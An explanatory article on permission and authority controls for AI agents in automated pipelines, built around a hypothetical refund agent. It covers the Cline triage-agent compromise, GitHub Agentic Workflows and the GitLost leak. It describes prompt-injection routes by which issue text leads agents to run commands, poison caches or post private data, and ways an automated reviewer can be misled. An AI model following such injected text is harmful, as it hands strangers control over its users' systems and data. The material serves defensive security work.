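# Permission and authority controls for AI agents in automated pipelines

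## What an agent in a pipeline is permitted to do, and what it can bring about

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Companies now place agents inside pipelines, which are chains of automated steps where each step's output is the next step's input. An agent may sort bug reports, write and run code, or prepare files that a release system then publishes, often with nobody watching each step. The rules and software that restrict such agents come largely from work on shared computers between the 1960s and the 1980s, when security researchers were worried about compilers and file utilities.

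A hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customer emails, looks up the matching orders and drafts refunds. It cannot pay anyone, but it adds each draft to a queue. Once an hour, a separate payment system pays every draft of up to $200 and emails the customer a confirmation with a short note the agent wrote.

The model in this arrangement only produces text. To get an order record, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, here an order number. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The database and the queue accept these requests because that software attaches a credential (a key or token that identifies the caller).

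An agent's credential can allow actions that fall outside its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual token for sending email does not specify the recipient or the task the message is for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is outside its task because it commits the company to a contract.

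What the agent reads can also change what it does. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user directly tricks a model into saying something its maker does not want it to say. In the shop, a customer's email could contain a complaint followed by a sentence telling the agent to refund somebody else's order.

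Training a model to ignore all such sentences would make it much less useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that agents learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is itself a set of outside instructions. They argue that an attack differs from a sensible change of plan in where the new instruction came from and how far it alters the task. They add that even if a model obeyed no embedded commands, what it read would still affect its actions. The shop's agent, for example, has to consider the customer's report of a broken parcel to do its job. Security designers therefore tend to assume that a stranger may sometimes steer the agent, and ask how much harm could follow.

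### Permission and authority

The standard way to limit misuse is to give an agent only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and applied it to every program and every user. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs for an investigator to examine after a misuse. They paired it with complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object.

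The shop pays every refund of up to $200 that its agent drafts. The shop still appears to comply, because the agent is only permitted to read the inbox, read order records and add rows to a queue.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on computer security, describes this gap as the difference between permission and authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through permitted interactions with other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a password file and Bob may not. But Bob may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks her to write, so he has the authority to change the file. The agent is in Bob's position, and the payment system is in Alice's. An earlier paper, *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), observed that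 the 1975 principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously.

Anyone can read permissions off an access list, but working out authority takes knowledge of how the programs in between behave. Miller writes that an analyst can get only a reliable "no" or a "maybe" from the list alone. Knowing something about the intermediate programs narrows the estimate, which helps with agents because a pipeline usually joins an unpredictable model to quite predictable software. The shop can assume that its agent may submit any draft at all and still bound the outcome by inspecting the payment system. If that system refuses any refund larger than the original order, and any second refund on the same order, the agent's authority shrinks although its permissions have not changed. Permissions can also shrink without reducing authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen,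 Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents by the outcomes they could reach and found that blocking one tool can leave the same outcomes reachable by another route.

An agent's authority can also grow when components that each work correctly are combined. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service, which does not receive the policy, then accepts a message to Bob. The paper's requirement, simplified, is E ⊆ P, where P is the set of effects that the approved policy allows and E is the set that the installed credentials and checks allow, described in the same terms. The message to Bob violates this requirement because it is in E but not in P.

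Limits on quantity can fail in a similar way. In another of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, but the agent delegates to two purchasing agents with an allowance of one item each, so together they can buy two. A single agent can also buy two if it repeats a request after a timeout and the first request had already gone through. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the total before it acts, with the check and the reservation made in one indivisible step. The shop has no such record, and its $200 limit applies to each draft, so twenty drafts can move $4,000.

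### The confused deputy

In these cases a service acts on a valid request without any information about who is behind it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had a licence to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to write debugging output there. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the output overwrote the billing information.

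According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and new sensitive files could appear at any time. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

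Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use, rather than a model's skill. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket. With capabilities, the compiler would have held one reference to the statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have had no reference to that file to give.

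Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as plain text. To open whichever files the user names, it needs access to all of the user's files. The command "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two files that the user's command shell has already opened, and these are all the access it needs for the job. (Unix gives it the user's full authority anyway, which was part of their complaint.)

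Agents are the same kind of deputy but are easier to confuse, because they hold a company's credentials, act for its users and read text from strangers, all in one context. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one of the messages requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service accepts the sub-agent's credential and makes the payment.

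Capabilities would help here. If the shop gave its agent a reference that covered only the orders of the customer who wrote the email, no email could trigger a refund on a stranger's order. An email could still trigger an unjustified refund on the writer's own order. The scope of the capability also matters, since one that covers a whole email service allows far more than most tasks need. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the capability discipline from end to end.

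### Five levels of least privilege

Many agents fall short of even the 1975 principle of least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Limiting access is hard partly because nobody knows the task in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task as a written request, for example to post a comment on one issue in a software project saying that the work is done. For that, the agent needs permission only to open the issue and comment on it. A follow-up request to summarize the issue calls for different permissions, and the system must work them out when the agent's context already contains text from strangers.

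Surapani and colleagues separate five levels at which a designer can narrow an agent's privileges. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop.

| Level | What the limit governs | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Inbox, order lookup and refund queue only |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs this tool | No refund draft before an order lookup |
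| Argument | The object, recipient or amount in the call | Only the writer's own order, up to the price paid |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | Order total and delivery date, without address or card details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A translation sub-agent gets the email text and no access to the queue |

A proper refund and a fraudulent one use the same tool at the same point in the task, so they differ in the arguments passed to the tool. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. All three restricted which tools an agent could see, but none checked the argument values of individual calls by default.

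### Three conditions for data theft

Even well-chosen limits on single calls can miss a harmful combination. Reading a customer record is harmless in itself, and so is sending a confirmation. Willison identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to send data out. The shop meets all three because its order records are private, the emails it receives come from strangers, and the note in the confirmation email can carry data out. This last route is easy to overlook because the agent has no permission to send email.

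The theft succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can access the data, and the data can reach the attacker, so removing any one of these conditions stops it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the spam message does not reach it. If it runs in a test environment with no private data, it has nothing sensitive to send. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the data does not reach the attacker.

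Which condition a designer can remove depends on the agent's job. The shop's agent has to read strangers' emails, and it needs some order data to judge a complaint, so the remaining option is to remove its ability to send data out. The shop can do this by replacing the agent's note with a fixed text and letting the payment system compute the amount. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest condition to restrict without making an agent much less useful. It takes care to find every route, though, because website requests, loaded images and links that a user clicks can all carry data.

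A fixed confirmation text protects the shop's records but not its money. Meta therefore widened the third condition to include any change the agent can make to outside systems. It advises that an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes and that a person may confirm a warning without thinking.

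### Where to set a limit, and what should enforce it

A designer can set limits at four places in a pipeline: the agent's outputs, the code it generates, the data that leaves the system, and the points where a person must approve. In the shop, the designer could limit outputs by having the queue accept only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. If an agent writes programs, other software can check the code before it runs. Limits on outgoing data often rely on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. An allowlist permits only the addresses listed in it.

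Human approval needs an approval threshold, a rule that decides which actions must wait for a person. The shop might send every refund above $50 to a clerk for approval. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different parties so that no single accident or deception can open it. Approval protects only the action it covers. As OpenAI notes, approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted path.

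At any of these places, either a fixed rule or a judgement can set the limit. A deterministic check is a rule enforced by ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. An automatic reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions, and it can make mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that these mistakes matter more in security than elsewhere because attackers can search for inputs that cause them. Even if a reviewer correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can look for the 1% it misses. The same objection applies to instructions in the agent's own prompt and to training. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose unauthorized actions less often and consider it a useful first filter, but they want the binding decision made outside the model.

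Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent, a research system that checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a written policy, reduced the success rate of attacks in benchmark tests from 41.2% to 2.2%. People can write Progent's policies by hand or let a language model generate them. Progent still enforces a model-generated policy deterministically, but the policy itself depends on the model's judgement.

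Rules also capture little of what an action means. A sandbox can block a command that would erase a disk, but it cannot determine whether a particular email belongs to the user's task. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off: a check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the protected resource is harder to get around. The shop's payment system, for example, will reliably refuse a $201 refund but will also pay $150 to a customer whose parcel arrived intact. Surapani and colleagues propose using fixed rules for absolute prohibitions and using risk estimates only for actions that the rules already allow, to decide which of those need a person's approval or closer logging.

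## Cline's issue-sorting agent: limited permissions that reached the release process

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, put the command-line program's downloads at about 418,000 in the month ending 17 February 2026. On that day, somebody outside the project published a new version of the program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the project had exposed its publishing credentials two months earlier, when it added an agent to sort the bug reports and requests that users post as issues on its GitHub page.

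### What the agent could reach

Cline keeps its code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions to run automated jobs. Each job runs on a temporary machine and starts when a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue or a scheduled time. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a job that had Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyze every new issue. The job's GitHub permissions were narrow. It could read the project's code, which was already public, and write to issues, but it could not change the code.

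Two other settings were much broader. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and the agent had a shell tool, which runs whatever commands the model writes. A successful prompt injection would let a stranger choose those commands. Cline later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Such commands would have done much less harm on an isolated temporary machine.

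The issue-sorting job ran on a temporary machine, but GitHub Actions lets jobs store build files, such as downloaded libraries, in a cache that later jobs reuse to save time. The job ran on the project's default branch (the main line of its code), so it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which publishes a test version of Cline. The release job held the publishing credentials and used files from the cache. Anyone who controlled the issue-sorting job could influence those files, and through them what the release job did.

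The agent's list of permissions was accurate, but it did not show that the agent could affect releases through files that another job trusted. Cline points out that any job in a repository can reach the cache, even if the job's definition never mentions caching. A reviewer who read only the issue-sorting job's definition would therefore have had no reason to think about releases. The reviewer would have needed a list of everything the job could write to and, for each item, the most privileged job that later read it.

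A separate weakness gave the nightly job's credentials more access than the job needed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that these tokens belonged to the publisher as a whole, so they could publish the production releases that ordinary users install as well as test versions.

### From the first report to the unauthorized package

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until 9 February, when Khan disclosed it publicly. Within 30 minutes of the disclosure, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs and began to replace its credentials.

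Cline replaced the tokens for the two stores that distribute its editor extension. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked the result on an npm page for managing the organization's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not display the exposed one.

Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorized party used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The main program was identical to the previous release's. The only functional change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer.

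Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 14 minutes after publication. Earlier versions came from Cline's automated release job with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account without one. npm still accepted it, and it stayed available for about eight hours. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, according to *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities.

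The usual estimate of about 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity. Build servers download packages too, so the figure is not a count of people. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Security companies disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because it has broad access to files and commands and normally keeps a service running in the background. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, found that the Cline package neither installed nor started that background service, and rated the impact low. The official advisory also rates the severity low. Plate's assessment fits this package better because it is based on what the package did, not on what OpenClaw can do in general. But the impact was low because of what the intruder chose to install, and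 as SafeDep notes, the same added instruction could have installed software that steals passwords.

Cline's other products escaped, for two different reasons:

| Product | Publishing credential | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line program on npm | Exposed, and still active after 9 February | One unauthorized version |
| Extension for the VS Code editor | Replaced on 9 February | No unauthorized versions |
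| Plugin for JetBrains editors | Kept in a separate repository, never exposed | No unauthorized versions |

The security of the VS Code extension depended on Cline replacing the tokens before anyone used them. The JetBrains plugin was not exposed in this way because the issue-sorting job could not reach its credentials. Cline checked every release from 21 December to 17 February against its source code or its records of authorized jobs, and reviewed all changes to its main code. It found no other unauthorized releases and no unauthorized changes, and reported that nobody had accessed user data. The agent's read-only permission had prevented the job from altering the source code, as intended.

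### Evidence on the theft of the token

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder obtained the npm token. Cline explains how an attacker could have reached it through the issue-sorting agent, and credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but its account includes no record tracing the token from those jobs to the person who used it. SafeDep says the exact method is unconfirmed, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" exploited the agent. The Hacker News treats the route as established, although it says the intruder's identity and aims are unclear. Khan says he tested the prompt injection on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own repository.

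The agent is the most likely route, given the signs in the nightly jobs, which had access to the same token. Even if the intruder got the token some other way, Cline accepts that a path existed from a public issue to its publishing credentials. This case is enough to show that read-only access to code does not always keep an agent away from releases. Nobody has counted the failed attempts against similar agents, so the success rate of this kind of attack is unknown.

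The case also does not isolate the agent's contribution. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), which announces a later change to the service, describes the same danger from shared caches for any job that outsiders can influence, with or without a language model. Cline's agent added a way for outsiders to run commands in a job that was only supposed to read their messages.

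Other projects have made related mistakes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined public workflows, the files that define such jobs, and found that text from an issue could pass through a model's output into steps with greater privileges. Its examples include a template from GitHub's official collection and an issue-sorting workflow that Google published and then changed after the researchers reported it. In these examples the text passed through the model's output rather than a cache, so removing shared caches would not have been enough.

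### The repairs

Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access. If an agent has no shell access, a stranger who misleads it cannot run arbitrary commands on its machine, and so cannot tamper with stored files, but could still distort its analysis of an issue. Cline did not replace the agent with a more restricted one, so the incident does not show how well such an agent would have resisted a similar attack.

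Cline's second repair was to stop using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. Those jobs now have to fetch or rebuild files they could have reused, but another job can no longer influence a release by changing the cache. This protection does not depend on how the agent behaves, and it also covers jobs that have no agent. Of Cline's changes, it most directly removes the agent's ability to influence releases, which did not appear in its permission list.

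Cline also switched to a newer way of proving its identity to npm, called trusted publishing. A traditional publishing token works for anyone who has a copy, from any machine, until the owner revokes it or it expires. With trusted publishing, the owner first registers the repository and job that may publish a package. When that job runs, GitHub issues a signed, short-lived statement of the job's identity. npm compares the statement with the registration and, if they match, lets the job publish. An intruder therefore has no long-lived token to copy and use eight days later.

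Cline had already adopted this method before the attack. Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases had used it, and Plate concluded from the package records that Cline had apparently still allowed publishing with the older tokens. The intruder published with one of those tokens. The fix was to make the short-lived method the only way to publish. npm's documentation already recommended restricting the older tokens once a project had set up trusted publishing.

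Short-lived credentials do not help if an attacker controls the job allowed to request them. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* counts 42 affected packages and notes that TanStack had no long-lived publishing token to steal. The malicious versions carried valid signed records of origin. These records identify the job that built a package, and they stay valid even if someone has tampered with the files the job used. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers discussing the breach focused on shared caches and on a type of job that outsiders can trigger. Cline therefore needs both its second and third repairs, because one protects the release job's inputs and the other prevents anyone from publishing with a copied token.

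The registration can also be faulty. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the company Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing identified a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, and an attacker could have exploited it without stealing a credential. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

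Cline's fourth repair deals with credentials that may already have leaked. Taking the agent offline on 9 February closed the path to the token but did not disable any copies of it. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works, or match its fingerprint (a short identifier computed from it), instead of relying on a management page. If they had tried to use the exposed token on 9 February, they would have found it still active. Cline is also setting up a process with deadlines for handling vulnerability reports, after leaving Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks.

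These repairs protect one project, but in June 2026 GitHub changed the default cache permissions for all projects. Until then, every job could write to the cache by default, including jobs that outsiders could trigger. Now a job gets read-only access if someone other than a project collaborator can trigger it and it runs in the shared context of the default branch. Cline's issue-sorting job met both conditions, so under the new rule it could have read the stored build files but not replaced them. In September GitHub added a setting called cache-mode, which Gooding (2026) describes in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* as a least-privilege control on the cache. Jobs that start on a schedule or after a change to the code still have write access by default, so an agent in one of those jobs could still affect a later release.

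## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent that can only propose changes

Cline removed its issue-sorting agent without building a safer replacement. GitHub now offers a ready-made tool for the same kind of work, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which is open source and runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub moved the tool out of public preview on 28 October 2026 and offers it on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans. It is intended for jobs such as sorting issues, investigating failed builds, updating documentation and writing tests.

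The agent in this system can read a project but cannot change it. It can only request actions, such as posting a comment or opening a pull request (a proposed code change that others can review and merge). GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs". After the agent stops, ordinary software in a separate job checks the requests and carries out the ones that pass. The agent's authority over the project therefore depends on which requests that job accepts.

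### From a plain-language file to a fixed job

A maintainer writes a workflow as a text file. The header contains settings such as the event that starts the workflow, the agent's read permissions, the network addresses it may contact and the outputs it may request. The body describes the task in plain English. A compiler turns this file into a standard GitHub Actions job definition.

Software enforces only the settings. The English instructions become part of the agent's prompt, so the model may misread an instruction to comment only on bug reports, or a prompt injection may override it. If the settings allow one comment per run, that limit holds whatever the model does.

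GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the compiler's checks. The compiler compares the settings with a schema, a formal list of valid fields and value types, so it can reject a misspelled limit instead of ignoring it. It also checks expressions, the placeholders that GitHub Actions fills in with live values when a job runs. It accepts only expressions that are on an allowlist and contain no secrets.

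The compiler then pins each outside component to one exact version. Workflows often refer to these components by a version label, such as v4, which a component's owner can later attach to different code, so the compiler replaces the label with the fingerprint of the exact version. Maintainers can also run three security scanners at this stage: actionlint checks for mistakes in the job definition, zizmor for weaknesses such as privilege escalation, and poutine for risks from third-party components.

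A strict mode, on by default, rejects write permissions for the agent's job and wildcards in the list of network domains, and requires the maintainer to state the network settings explicitly. The compiler also computes a fingerprint of the settings, which the workflow checks before each run. If someone has edited the compiled file to remove a limit, the run stops. Anyone who can change the source file can still remove a limit there and recompile, so GitHub relies on code review and protected branches to prevent that.

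All of these checks happen before the agent starts. They limit which components a workflow loads and how those components connect, but not what the agent does with them.

### An agent without secrets

The steps of a GitHub Actions job normally share one machine, where any process can read the credentials stored in environment variables and files. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains that a prompt injection could make an agent with a shell tool search the machine for credentials and then publish them in an issue or send them to a website.

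GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment on the same machine, and keeps the important credentials in other containers. The agent sends each language model request to a proxy, which adds the model credential and passes the request on. The agent never receives the credential, so it cannot leak it, but the agent and any other program in its container can still use the credential through the proxy. GitHub's security documentation warns against treating the proxy as a check on who is calling.

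A second trusted container, the gateway, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and each tool server runs in its own container. The agent reads issues and code through one of these servers, which has read-only access to GitHub.

A firewall controls the agent's remaining network traffic. It sends web requests through a filter that allows only listed domains and drops everything else. The program that sets up the firewall gives up its permission to change the network rules before starting the agent.

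GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected locations behind empty folders. Full isolation would make a coding agent much less useful, because it needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine. Reinstalling them all inside the container would duplicate work and require more openings in the firewall.

GitHub says it aims for agents with "zero access to secrets", but its technical rules are slightly less strict. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) allows the agent a read-only token. An attacker who stole this token could not change a repository, but could read any private repositories it covers.

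### How a request becomes a change

GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the current reference for maintainers, lists more than 50 types of output, from comments and labels to pull requests and tickets in other companies' software. The maintainer chooses which types to enable, and the agent gets a tool for each one. Each type has a maximum number of requests per run, often one by default.

When the agent calls one of these tools, software checks the format of the call and adds the call to a file. Some limits apply immediately. A comment may contain at most 65,536 characters, ten mentions of other users and, by default, 50 links. If the agent exceeds a limit, it gets an error message explaining the problem and can try again. The later job repeats the check in case something has altered the file.

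After the agent stops, another program searches the agent's files for secrets. It looks for the exact value of each secret the workflow refers to and replaces all but the first three characters with asterisks. This works well for known passwords and tokens, but GitHub acknowledges in its specification that unusual or disguised credentials can escape detection.

The stored requests then go to a threat-detection job, where a separate model with a security-focused prompt checks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's scope. This model has no write permissions and receives only the stored requests, the proposed code changes and the original prompt. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one could also mislead the other. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to the job.

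If the reviewer finds a threat, the workflow normally ends before anything reaches the project. The specification also defines a more lenient warning mode, whose effect depends on the type of output:

- Merges, closures and label changes do not go ahead.
- An attempt to add code to an existing pull request becomes a new pull request with a warning.
- A comment or new issue carries a prominent caution notice.

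The notice could stop a reader from following bad advice in a comment. It helps much less if the comment contains private data, because the data is already public when the notice appears.

### Three pull requests allowed, five requested

Suppose an agent improves a project's documentation every night, and the project's maintainer allows three pull requests per run. One night the agent requests five. The description of one links to a website that is not on the maintainer's list of allowed domains.

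GitHub's March article uses a limit of three pull requests as an example. Under the specification, if an agent requests five, all five fail, including the first three. The table shows how the final job handles this case and one in which the agent requests only three. In both cases, the requests have no other faults and have passed the threat-detection job.

| Stage | Check | Five requests, one with the link | Three requests, one with the link |
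|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format of each request | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Number of requests | All five fail | Pass |
| 3 | Cleaning of text | Not reached | Software cleans the text |
| 4 | Links | Not reached | Software replaces the link |
| 5 | Target repository | Not reached | Pass |
| 6 | References to other items | Not reached | Pass |
| 7 | Call to GitHub | None | Three draft pull requests open |

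The link does not matter in the first case, because the count check comes before the link check. The maintainer gets an error report with the number of requests, the limit, the five titles and instructions for raising the limit. The agent has already stopped by then, and it may have received five success messages. In the specification's sample code, a success message confirms only that the software has recorded a request.

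GitHub rejects the whole group to avoid leaving a project in an inconsistent state, which could happen if the fourth pull request contained a file that the first one needed. But this also discards the useful proposals from an excessive run, so a prompt injection can block a night's work just by making the agent ask for too much.

In the second case, stage 3 cleans the text before anyone sees it, for example by removing hidden comments and neutralizing commands at the start that might trigger another program. Stage 4 then replaces the link with a note that its domain is unauthorized, and the pull request opens with the rest of its description intact. In the May 2026 specification, this stage filters links only if the maintainer has supplied a list of domains. The current reference describes a stricter default that allows GitHub's own domains and replaces other links with "(redacted)". In both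 documents, the filter applies to text such as titles, descriptions and comments. A reviewer has to catch links inside changed files, because those are part of the code.

The limit applies to each type of output separately. If the agent had also requested a comment announcing its five pull requests, that comment could still appear even though none of the pull requests existed. GitHub has since let agents mark one request as dependent on another. If the agent did this, the comment would wait for the pull requests and fail if they failed. Marking is optional, and it cannot undo requests that have already succeeded.

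The limit of three pull requests also applies to each run separately, so if ten events start ten runs, the agent can open 30. The shop's $200 refund limit had the same weakness.

### What the specification guarantees

The specification is a working draft, dated 19 May 2026, that sets out seven security properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permission separation | The agent never holds a credential that can write to GitHub |
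| Validation first | An invalid request never reaches GitHub |
| Enforceable limits | Requests that exceed a configured maximum fail |
| Content integrity | Software cleans the agent's text before publication |
| Traceability | Each new item identifies the workflow run that created it |
| Containment | Requests can change another repository only if it is on an allowlist |
| Denial by default | Without an allowlist, requests can change only the workflow's own repository |

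The specification also states these properties formally. In simplified notation, permission separation requires that, at every moment *t* while the agent runs,

permissions(agent, *t*) ∩ W = ∅

where W is the set of permissions to write to GitHub. The two sets must have no member in common. This rule restricts the agent's permissions, but not the authority it has through the job that can write.

These are requirements for software that follows the specification, not test results. The draft recommends an official set of conformance tests for a future version but does not include one. All seven properties concern what the agent can write. None limits what it can read or requires checking whether the text it proposes to publish came from a private source. GitHub acknowledges part of this gap in its list of remaining risks, which includes "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content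 within configured limits".

Maintainers can also bypass the system's protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly. A custom job receives the agent's output and does whatever its author programmed it to do. If it passes that output to a release system, the seven properties guarantee little about what happens next.

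The specification does address files that one run stores for another, an indirect route of the kind that exposed Cline's release job. Since March 2026 it has sorted agents' stored files into four levels of trust, based on how thoroughly people have reviewed the content a run works with. The highest level is for content that has passed review and become part of the main code, and the lowest is for runs without a trust policy. A run can read files stored at its own level or a higher one, but runs at higher levels cannot read its files. An agent that reads a stranger's proposal therefore cannot plant a file in the stored memory of an agent that works only on reviewed code. The rule covers this memory, not every cache in a repository.

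### Outputs that take effect without review

The agent can only propose changes, but many of its proposals take effect without a person looking at them. GitHub's reference warns that outputs can publish content, change metadata or merge pull requests automatically, depending on the settings. The table lists the main cases.

| Output | Default limit per run | What happens once the checks pass |
|---|---|---|
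| Comment | 1 | It appears immediately |
| New issue | 1 | It appears immediately |
| Labels | 5 requests, each with up to 10 labels | They apply immediately |
| Pull request | 1 | It opens as a draft, and the main code stays the same until a merge |
| Review of a pull request | 1 | It appears immediately and can be an approval |
| Approval of a waiting workflow run | 1 | The waiting run can go ahead |
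| Merge of a pull request (experimental) | 1 | The code changes if the configured conditions hold |

A pull request gives people the most opportunity to judge a change, because a draft doesn't alter the code until someone merges it. That protection weakens if the maintainer has enabled automatic merging or lets the agent approve pull requests. By default, an agent that is allowed to submit reviews can also approve pull requests. GitHub recommends restricting it to comments.

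An agent's small outputs can have large effects when they trigger other programs. For example, some projects use labels to start workflows, and GitHub's reference suggests blocking those labels. An agent can also have permission to start other workflows directly and supply their inputs. The maintainer must list the allowed workflows in advance, but the effect still depends on what each workflow does with its inputs.

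If the maintainer configures no outputs, the compiler still lets the agent create one issue per run, with the workflow's name in the title and as a label. This is convenient for an agent that writes reports, but in a public repository it also lets the agent publish text even if the workflow's author never considered outputs. The maintainer can turn this default off with a single setting.

Maintainers can require human approval by attaching the output job to a protected environment in GitHub Actions, whose rules can make the job wait for a named reviewer. They can also use staged mode, for all outputs or a single type, to see what the system would have done without it taking the action. If the threat-detection job has blocked a run, a repository administrator or maintainer can replay the run's stored requests. This is useful after a false alarm, but it also lets that person overrule the threat-detection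 job.

### GitLost

On 7 July 2026, the AI security company Noma Security disclosed a leak, which it called GitLost, through GitHub Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that a single issue in a public repository was enough to extract data from private ones. In *GitLost*, Noma's own account, Levi calls the vulnerability critical and explains that the public and private repositories had to belong to the same organization.

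InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. Its agent could read the organization's public and private repositories and was allowed to request a comment. The agent followed a prompt injection in the issue, and the contents of a private repository's README file appeared in a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, Noma published the record of the run as part of its disclosure.

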